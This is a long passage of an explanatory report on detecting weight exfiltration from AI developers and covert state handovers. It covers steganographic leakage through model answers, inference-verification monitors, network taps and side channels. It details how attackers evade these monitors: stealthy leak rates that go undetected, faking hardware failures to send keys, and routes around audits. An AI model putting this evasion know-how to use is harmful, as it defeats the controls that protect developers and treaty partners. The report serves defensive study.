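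Disposal is the weak point in tracking drives. Drives often fail, and a technician who removes a broken one has a good reason to carry it away. If the inventory lists a drive as destroyed before anyone destroys it, no drive will appear to be missing even if that one never reaches the shredder. Anthropic says it has procedures for destroying storage media securely. A second person could watch the destruction and record the drive's serial number.

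An inventory also won't reveal a drive the insider brought from home, since that drive was never on the list. The developer then has to rely on port controls, searches and the storage log, which will show a full read of the weights if the logging works.

A drive that has left the building may still be hours or days away from the recipient. If the insider flies abroad with it, police might have until the plane lands. Uploading the file from the insider's home at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. An analyst who reads the alarm the same evening could still be in time, but the developer can no longer stop the delivery by cutting its own connection and has to persuade the police to act before the next morning.

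## Delivery hidden in a model's ordinary answers

An upload limit can cap how much text leaves a data centre, but it can't block all of it, because customers pay for answers. The inference server that generates those answers also holds the weights. An intruder or insider who takes control of its software can make it hide pieces of the weights in the wording of its answers, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account can collect them. Hiding a message inside something innocent-looking is called steganography.

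The other checks on a developer's network would probably miss weights hidden in a model's answers. The accomplice sends a normal request and gets a fluent reply of normal length. Subtracting customers' answers from the outgoing data leaves nothing unexplained, since the hidden data adds no bytes. The storage log shows only the serving software loading the model, as usual.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an inference server send messages only in response to requests. (Rinberg also led the study of compressing answers.) This makes the recipient's job harder, because someone has to ask for every piece of the file from outside, which takes accounts, money and a great many questions.

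### Filters that read the text

A pattern filter searches outgoing text for anything that looks like part of a file, such as a long run of random characters. It would catch raw weights pasted into an answer. But it could also flag text that programmers request for good reasons, and it would miss data hidden in ordinary sentences, which contain no such pattern.

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how surprising the text is. If the small model gave the tokens in an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

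perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Four tokens to which the small model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if each had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have an average perplexity of 100,000 or more, so a filter can easily separate gibberish from English.

A perplexity threshold can't detect data hidden only in a server's choice among reasonable answers. Most questions have many such answers, so the resulting text has ordinary perplexity. Lowering the threshold would flag legitimate answers that are unpredictable, such as lists of passwords or part numbers.

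This weakness extends beyond perplexity. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that, if standard cryptography works, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide data so that the filter flags it hardly more often than ordinary text. The proof doesn't show that the method would be fast enough to use.

Filters still reduce how much an attacker can send, because a free choice among all tokens could carry about 16 bits per token and plausible text carries far less. But the same small model could compress the text, which would also allow a lower upload limit. It may be better to run the filter on each group of servers before compression, so that staff can see which group is producing strange text.

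### Recomputing an answer

The developer has information that a text filter ignores, because it can work out which token the model should have chosen.

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score. In one common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the choice.

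Inference verification relies on this repeatability. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, it works as follows:

1. A computer between the inference server and the customers logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through the model and uses the seed to find the token that the model should have chosen at every position.
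4. It compares those tokens with the ones the customer received and scores any mismatches.
5. Staff investigate if the mismatches go beyond what honest servers produce.

In step 3, the verification server takes the customer's answer as given and checks each token against the text before it. If the server wrote its own answer instead, one harmless difference near the beginning could change the rest of the text, and almost every later token would fail to match. Checking also takes less computing time than writing, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput.

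Some other verification methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because a dishonest server could write any text it liked, run it through the real model and report the resulting calculations. Those calculations would be correct, but they would show only that the model had processed the text, not that it had generated it.

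### Harmless mismatches

Two uncompromised computers running the same model don't always choose the same token, even with the same seed. Computers round the numbers they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

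A language model's answers can change with the number of requests the server is handling, because the load can affect the order of additions in the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can also change the answers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services' answers vary even when the services are set to always pick the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test with that setting in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt.

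These made-up totals show how rounding can change a token:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 3.10 | 0.42 | 3.52 |
| fast | 2.70 | 0.81 | 3.51 |
| rapid | 1.90 | 0.20 | 2.10 |

The model should choose "quick". If another chip calculates the first two scores as 3.09 and 2.71, the order of their totals reverses and the model chooses "fast", which is a harmless mismatch. If the server had sent "rapid", rounding would be a poor explanation, because it would have had to close a gap of 1.42. Karvonen and colleagues use this gap, between the token the model should have chosen and the one the server sent, as their basic measure of suspicion.

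They found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly and that the rest typically had only two or three alternatives. Running conditions make a large difference. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of the points where they could have. With a Llama model on machines they controlled, the figure was 0.2%.

The trusted copy also has to match the real service. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that the DiFR test wrongly flagged honest servers that stored each weight in 4 bits, because the reference model used full precision. A developer knows which version it runs, but it would have to update the verification server whenever it changed its chips or serving software.

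Exact recomputation would solve most of these problems, since every mismatch would then be suspicious. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that common serving software can support this without slowing down, if the verifier has the right information about how the server ran. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies mix different chips and software, as frontier developers do.

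### The most that could get past the check

Rinberg and colleagues didn't try to guess how an attacker would hide data. They calculated the most that anyone could hide without failing the check. If the verification server would accept only one token at some position, a compromised server has no choice there and can't convey anything. If it would accept *n* tokens, then

hidden data at that position ≤ log₂(n) bits

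The experiments used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the check reduced the leak to less than 0.5% of its theoretical maximum, so a transfer that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

That overstates the gain for a developer that already filters its model's output. The theoretical maximum assumes the attacker can choose any token, which would produce gibberish that a perplexity filter could catch. But Rinberg and colleagues also assume the attacker has every advantage, such as knowing exactly which tokens the check will accept, so a real attacker would probably leak less than their limit allows.

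The paper gives its false-alarm rate inconsistently, even in the latest version. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, since the paper's graphs show the rate as a percentage. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer is

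1 − 0.9999^500 = about 5%

At 1%, it would be about 99%.

The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 that do. At 1 TB of text a day and 2 KB per answer, the sample is about 0.0025% of a day's traffic. The selection has to be secret, because otherwise a compromised server could leave hidden data out of the answers that would be checked.

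The limit also holds only if the log records what customers actually received, the verification server has not been compromised, and the attacker cannot choose the random numbers. As with the access logs, separate staff should run the server. It holds another copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the developer can give it an extremely low upload limit.

Replies could also carry hidden data outside their words, such as in their timing. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such routes from their calculation and recommend sending replies at a steady pace. They also advise developers not to show customers token probabilities or let them set the seed, since both could help a recipient.

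The tests left out a technique many companies use to speed up a large model, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which would give a compromised server more tokens to choose from. Rinberg and colleagues think their method can be extended to cover this.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker may alter so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. The developer then has to combine weak evidence from many answers, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 250 checks would produce at least one 92% of the time.

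Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by keeping a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a telling mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer counts. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a telling mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If a compromised server produces telling mismatches in six of its first ten answers, the score is

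5.5^6 × 0.5^4 = about 1,730

The alarm goes off at 200, so the monitor catches this server by its tenth answer.

On an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow. The gambler's chance of ever having $200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have set *q* too low, so the total chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is at most 1%.

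Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so the monitor can't treat every mismatch as a sign of hidden data. It uses the gap between the two highest totals, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but rarely a clear lead. The monitor keeps seven scores, one counting all mismatches and six counting only those where the lead was above a certain size, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

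Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers. The simpler one doesn't know the seed, so it sometimes changes a token where one choice had a clear lead. The stealthier one knows the seed and changes tokens only at near-ties, which looks more like rounding but leaves less room for data. They ran each attack at least once on four open models and created 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by resampling the results. The table shows the stealthier attack at the fastest rate they tested.

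| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Simpler attack: median answers before the alarm | Stealthier attack: hidden bits per token | Stealthier attack: share caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor detected the simpler attack in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. At slower leak rates, it often missed the stealthier attack on the first two models as well. On Qwen3-32B, for example, it detected the leak in every sequence at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but in only 5.6% of sequences at 0.010 bits per token.

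The stealthier attack did best on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both divide their weights among experts, as Kimi K2 does. In such models, small rounding differences may send a token to different experts and so cause larger differences in the scores. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. If it is, the problem could affect many larger models.

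A busy service produces 250 answers quickly, so longer monitoring might catch some of the leaks these tests missed. A better estimate of *q*, which the tests based on only 125 honest answers per model, would also make the monitor more sensitive. But an attacker could keep leaking weights indefinitely if its telling mismatches were no more frequent than an honest server's.

Checking only a sample of the answers delays detection but doesn't necessarily let much data out. If every answer carries hidden data and the developer checks one in 10,000, about 140,000 answers will have gone out by the time the developer has checked the 14 needed to detect the simpler attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At roughly 280 tokens per answer and 0.12 bits of hidden data per token, those answers contain about 0.6 MB of hidden data, less than a millionth of the example file.

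The published formula could be slow to detect an attack that begins after a long honest period. New mismatches don't affect the score until their average rate since monitoring began exceeds *q*. If *q* is 10% and 1,000 honest answers had telling mismatches 5% of the time, a server whose rate suddenly rises to 60% could send about 100 more answers before the score starts to change. The tests didn't cover this case, because their simulated attacks began with the first answer. Restarting the score regularly would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

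The 1% guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the serving software resemble those used to estimate *q*. A new product or software update could cause false alarms until the developer estimates *q* again. If someone has already compromised the server by then, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

### The earlier detector's alarm rule

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the token labels that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed. A token is safe if it is reasonably likely given the seed. A less likely token is suspicious if it ranks near the top of the model's own scores, before the random numbers are applied, and dangerous if it ranks lower. In the comparison, the first dangerous token triggered an alarm.

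This rule missed every sequence from the simpler attack and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. The attack used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so the rule classified its mismatches as suspicious and never as dangerous. Honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and the rule classified any rounding difference there as dangerous.

The result is a good reason not to use that alarm rule, but Rinberg and colleagues never proposed it. They left each developer to decide how to combine the labels. A rule that counted suspicious tokens might have detected the simpler attack, which produced many of them, but the comparison didn't test such a rule. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, so the two teams aren't really rivals.

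An alarm from either method shows only that a server isn't behaving as expected. Software bugs are much more common than thefts of weights, so they would probably cause most real alarms. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Finding such bugs gives a developer a reason to run the checks even if nobody ever tries to steal the model.

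Acting on these alarms is also easier than acting on suspicions about staff, because the developer can take the server out of service without accusing anyone. It can then find out who last changed the server's software and which customers received the odd answers. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding back an answer that fails the check and generating it again. To protect customers' privacy, they propose counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely only when a count is high.

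### How long the whole file would take

The stealthier attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B escaped at 0.03 bits per token. If a developer sends out 1 TB of text a day, at four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens, and the daily leak is

250 billion × 0.03 ÷ 8 = about 0.94 GB

At that rate, the 1 TB example file takes about 1,070 days, or nearly three years, even if the attacker controls every inference server.

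The calculation assumes that the attacker can't leak faster without getting caught, which nobody has shown for a frontier model. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the monitor missed almost every leak at 0.046 bits per token, a rate that would cut the transfer time to under two years. Rinberg and colleagues' upper limit of 0.5% corresponds to about 0.08 bits per token, which would cut it to 400 days.

Traffic and file size matter just as much. At 4 TB of text a day, the three years shrink to about nine months, or to less than five months if the recipient can use a version half the size. The tests covered only text. Images and audio could hide more data, so a developer that offers them would need separate checks.

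Assuming that the recipient receives every answer strongly favours the attacker, because most answers go to other people. The distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even sustaining that rate every day, a recipient would need almost ten years to collect the file at 25,000 tokens per exchange, the top of the range implied by Lambert's estimate for the earlier campaigns. A reseller or another intermediary that handles many customers' answers could collect it faster.

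The recipient would also have to pay for about 270 trillion tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's 2024 upper bound on the cost of running a model, the total would be $1.3 billion, comparable to the cost of training a frontier model. The recipient might avoid the bill by using fraudulent accounts, but a developer is likely to notice unpaid usage on that scale.

### Why small secrets stay exposed

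Like an upload limit, this protection works only for large secrets. The table is based on the same assumed rate of 0.03 bits per token and an assumed recipient who gets 2.5 billion tokens a day, or 1% of the developer's text.

| Secret | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 8,500 | Under a second |
| 10 MB adapter | 2.7 billion | About a day |
| 200 MB adapter | 53 billion | 3 weeks |
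| 1 TB weights file | 270 trillion | About 290 years |

Even a customer with a single account could collect the key in 17 answers of 500 tokens. The stealthier attack usually went undetected for much longer than that. The simpler attack leaks faster and could send a key in a few answers before it was detected.

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs only the key to open it. Monitoring the model's answers can't reliably prevent the attacker from sending the key out in them. The developer therefore has to keep the keys to its backups off the inference servers, so that someone who takes control of a server can't find one there.

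## Transfers made by the model's owner or government

The checks on logs, networks, drives and answers all rely on the developer wanting to keep its weights to itself. In a secret handover, either the developer is willing to share them or its government overrules it.

Suppose three states agree that none of them will give a frontier model to another country without telling the other two. One state's government then decides to secretly supply a model to an ally that can't train its own, and orders the developer to cooperate and keep quiet. That government now controls the logs, the network and the guards, and the two governments entitled to know about the transfer are abroad.

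### Why the company's detectors stop working

| Detector | What the sending state can do |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Have two trusted people approve the copy |
| Access log | Record the copy as a backup, or leave it out |
| Canary files | Avoid them, since it knows where they are |
| Upload limit | Raise it, or use another cable |
| Inference verification | Run the check itself and ignore the result |
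| Searches and drive inventories | Tell the guards to let the courier through |

When a model's owner or government makes the transfer, the detectors may still work as designed, but their alarms go to people who already know about it. The transfer also needs almost no preparation at the source. An engineer can be ordered to copy the weights to a portable drive, and an official can take the drive abroad in a diplomatic bag, which customs officers are not allowed to open.

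If a company hides a transfer from its own government, police can search its offices and question its staff. A government has no such powers over another state, so it depends on whatever access that state has agreed to and on what its own spies can find out.

### Six layers of outside checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks on a state into six layers: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

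But they designed the layers for large, long-running projects, not for copying a file. A secret training run draws power for weeks, whereas reading out 1 TB makes no noticeable difference to a data centre's electricity use. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors, whistleblowers and interviews would probably be unreliable even for detecting someone running a frontier model on a small scale. They are more hopeful about chip features and taps. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them.

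*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates the feasibility of many of the same measures. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. "High" feasibility means there is no known major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the measure needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The times below cover design and installation. The ratings are MIRI's, but what each measure could reveal about a handover is this report's inference.

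| Measure | What it could reveal about a handover | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | The plan, if someone involved talks | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Conflicting accounts | High | Under 1 year |
| Human intelligence sources | The plan, from either country | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | A new data centre, but not the model in it | High | Under 1 year |
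| Joint control of a site's boundary and gates | Drives leaving the site | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | Unusual traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Any attempt to move them | Medium | 1–5 years |

A high rating means that a measure is practical, but doesn't indicate how often it would catch a violation. MIRI rated joint control of gates as a way to stop people removing AI chips, which come in heavy servers, but a memory card full of weights is much harder to find. The catalogue warns that inspectors could fairly easily confirm protection against chip theft, but would have more trouble confirming the much stronger security that weights need.

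All the estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The catalogue describes its assumptions as very optimistic and most of its ratings as low-confidence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, shows how the layers might fit into a treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and some AI research. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, and each country could demand inspections of suspicious sites, interview staff, hear from whistleblowers and use its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

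### Employees as witnesses

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of the 287 had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^287 = about 94%

A handover might involve only six people, such as an official, an executive, two engineers, a courier and a recipient. On the same assumption, the chance drops to about 6%. It could be even lower, since the state would pick people it trusts.

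A formal whistleblower programme is meant to raise those odds. Ordinary anonymous messaging tools don't protect someone if the state has tampered with their computer or can film their screen. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors have secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a longer one wouldn't give a whistleblower away.

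During the visit, the employee reads the parts of the state's declarations that concern their work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. The employee can then say whether those parts are true. This could expose a transfer even if nobody involved in it talks. A storage engineer who knows nothing of the plan might notice that a copy of the weights is missing from the declared list, or remember a drive that was sent to a site the list doesn't mention.

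The state could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors can compare the team with published research and social media, test whether its members know what their jobs require, and check whether its size is plausible.

Whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk, and Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their tips help it collect. Rewards may attract false accusations, so inspectors should pay only when they can confirm a claim independently. Both sides would agree on the inspectors' questions in advance, to reassure the state that inspectors aren't using the visits to collect trade secrets.

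An employee may accidentally reveal a violation in an interview with inspectors. For example, if one engineer remembers spending a week preparing drives and a colleague says nothing unusual happened, the inspectors can ask about the contradiction. Employees who have rehearsed the same story may avoid detection. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

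Both methods may weaken as AI systems take over engineering work, since fewer people would see what is going on. Developers could train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

None of this applies to the ally, which never signed the agreement and doesn't have to let anyone interview its engineers. The other two states have to rely on their intelligence services to learn what happens there. This has precedent, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, but a state without a strong service has to trust a state that has one.

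### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

Network taps don't depend on anyone talking. The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April. It works in six steps:

1. All cables between a data centre and the outside world run through a gateway. The gateway sits just inside the point where the site removes or adds internet encryption, so it normally handles readable data.
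2. Each packet of data has a header, a kind of address label, with some fields that the owner could fill with a hidden message. The gateway overwrites these with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each number and commit to their part before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
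4. It calculates a hash of the contents of each batch of packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of the same light signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is going out.
5. The owner stores the original data. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
6. The owner sends that data to a separate, secure computing centre. The centre checks that it matches the hashes and reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answers. The auditor gets the verdict without seeing the data.

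Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway but left the details of the final step to other research. Their main advance is that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. It is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw, so each side uses its own devices and monitors the other's through the splitters.

If the sending state uploads the weights through a tapped cable, the auditor receives a hash of each batch of data. When the auditor later asks for a batch that contains weights, the state has to hand over part of the weights, refuse, or supply other data that won't match the hash.

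The auditor doesn't need to ask for much. Suppose the data centre sends out 100 TB a month in batches of 1 GB, and 1 TB of that is the weights. One batch in 100 is then incriminating, and a random selection of 460 batches has a 99% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99^460 = about 99%

The ally may have been using the model for weeks by the time of the audit. Taps of this kind can't stop a handover, so their value is in deterring states by making them expect to be caught.

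Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### What could still get through the gateway

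The gateway can't rewrite a model's answers, so the owner can hide weights in their wording. Taking Rinberg and colleagues' results on inference verification, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape even if the secure computing centre reran the answers. A site with 200,000 accelerators, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

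At that rate, sending the 1 TB example file takes about 2.3 days. The stealthy attacker who needed almost three years had only 250 billion tokens a day to work with, compared with about 35 trillion here. A thief would struggle to arrange that many requests, but a state can generate them itself and have all the answers sent to its ally. The auditor might well become suspicious if one foreign customer was using an entire data centre.

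The best remedy is exact recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that DeepSeek released in 2026 for its V4 model. The software is supposed to make answers repeatable with little loss of speed.

The owner can also send data by faking hardware failures. If a server stops partway through an 8,000-token answer, the stopping point can convey about 13 bits. A site of that size would normally have about 96 hardware failures a day, enough to convey roughly 1,250 bits. Sending the weights this way would take about 18 million years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only 20 failures, or about five hours. An ally that already held an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it.

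### Signals that bypass the cables

A state that expects its cables to be tapped may instead try to send the weights through a side channel, which is an unintended or hidden route for information. A server could send radio signals, vibrate the floor or vary the current in a power line, and a receiver outside the monitored area could pick up the message.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes. The first three rates in the table come from experiments it cites, and the last two are within the limit it proposes.

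| Route | Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits a second | 5 days |
| Ultrasound across 0.7 metres of air | 800 kilobits a second | 4 months |
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |
| Any route, held to 5 kilobits a second | 5 kilobits a second | 51 years |
| Any route, held to 1 kilobit a second | 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |

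Blocking hidden signals completely would be extremely expensive, so MIRI aims only to limit them to single-digit kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, sending even a fairly small model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

A standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, sets the maximum rate:

maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

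Inspectors can weaken the sender's signal with metal enclosures and filters, and drown it out by broadcasting noise. If the sender can use a 1-gigahertz range of frequencies (the bandwidth), the noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal to limit the radio channel to 1 kilobit a second. Some enclosures built to an American intelligence specification weaken radio signals by more than that factor, but AI servers need openings for air, power and cooling water, which make them harder to shield.

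Other defences are simpler. Letting the cooling water fall through the air into a tank breaks the path that sound could take along the pipes. A sheet of toughened glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. Looking for hidden transmitters by taking racks apart could destroy the racks, which cost about $4 million each. If 1% of the racks contained a transmitter, dismantling ten at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding any, even if the inspectors never overlooked one. MIRI isn't sure whether such searches favour the inspector or the cheat. Its conclusions rest on a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has tested the complete set of defences.

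The kilobit limit also has to apply to the whole site. MIRI's example puts an enclosure around every eight racks, which hold 576 accelerators, so a site with 200,000 accelerators would have about 350 enclosures. If each leaked a different part of the weights at 5 kilobits a second, together they could send

350 × 5,000 = 1.75 million bits a second

With hidden transmitters in hundreds of places, the state could cut the time to transfer 1 TB from 51 years to 53 days. Inspectors would have more chances to find a transmitter, and the building's outer wall might block some of the signals. Even so, a limit that looks very safe for one enclosure can be much too loose for a large data centre.

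### Ways around the checks

A courier can still carry out in a pocket data that a hidden transmitter would need decades to send. The other two states therefore need their own people at the gate alongside the host's guards, and the right to search everyone, though even a search can miss a memory card.

Copies made before the taps were installed are a bigger problem. The sending state could give its ally the weights before monitoring starts, and no later record would show it. Watching the ally delete its copy wouldn't prove much either, as the Khan network's digital designs showed. Monitoring can therefore verify a ban on transfers only for models trained inside monitored sites after monitoring begins. Older copies remain unaccounted for, though they matter less as models improve.

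Taps also miss any site the state hasn't declared, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. A state could train a second model in a secret data centre and give that one away. A data centre big enough for training might show up in satellite images or chip sales, but a single server holding a finished copy probably wouldn't.

Some data will be off limits to auditors even at a declared site, such as medical records, military work or files that customers have encrypted themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest letting small data owners vouch for their own data, and keeping stored originals for perhaps only days. Each concession makes a covert transfer easier to hide. In the example data centre, which sends out 100 TB a month, exempting 1% of the traffic would leave room for the whole weights file. If the owner may delete originals after three days, the auditor must pick the right batch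 within that time.

The state may refuse an inspection or claim that it has lost the originals. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements allow others to treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation. A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose 80% of cheating states would refuse a particular inspection, and 5% of honest ones would do so to protect other secrets. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 16, which would raise a 5% prior probability of a handover to about 46%. That justifies more pressure, but it doesn't prove a handover or show where the copy is.

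### Whether the checks would deter a state

The argument for layered verification is that a state that has promised to comply loses if the others catch it cheating once, and it can't be sure what their sensors will pick up or who among its own staff will talk. MIRI contrasts this with ordinary computer security, where a defender who makes one mistake may lose the secret. The layers also support one another, since a state needs technicians to defeat the taps, and any of them could become a witness.

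Suppose that a search at the gate has a 50% chance of exposing a handover, the state's own staff 6% and a spy in the ally's government 20%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − 0.5 × 0.94 × 0.8 = about 62%

But the state can choose its route. If it has an old copy of the weights outside the monitored site, nothing has to leave the site, and the chance of detection drops to about 25%. Baker and colleagues say of verification in general that a careful cheat goes where the risk of detection is lowest.

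The opposing argument is that a single undetected transfer defeats a ban, however good the checks are. Arms control can tolerate small violations because a few hidden missiles rarely change the military balance, but an ally that receives one copy of the weights has the whole model and can copy it as often as it likes. Exposing the transfer a year later might embarrass the sender, but the ally would still have the model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

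If the ban is meant to keep a dangerous model from ever reaching another country, the sceptics have the better case, because a 25% chance of exposure leaves a 75% chance of failure. The checks look more useful against a lasting arrangement, because an ally that wants to stay near the frontier needs a new model every few months. With ten handovers over five years, each with an independent 25% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 94%. A state that used the same few trusted people every time would face a lower risk, but it would still have to rely on all of them to stay silent for five years.
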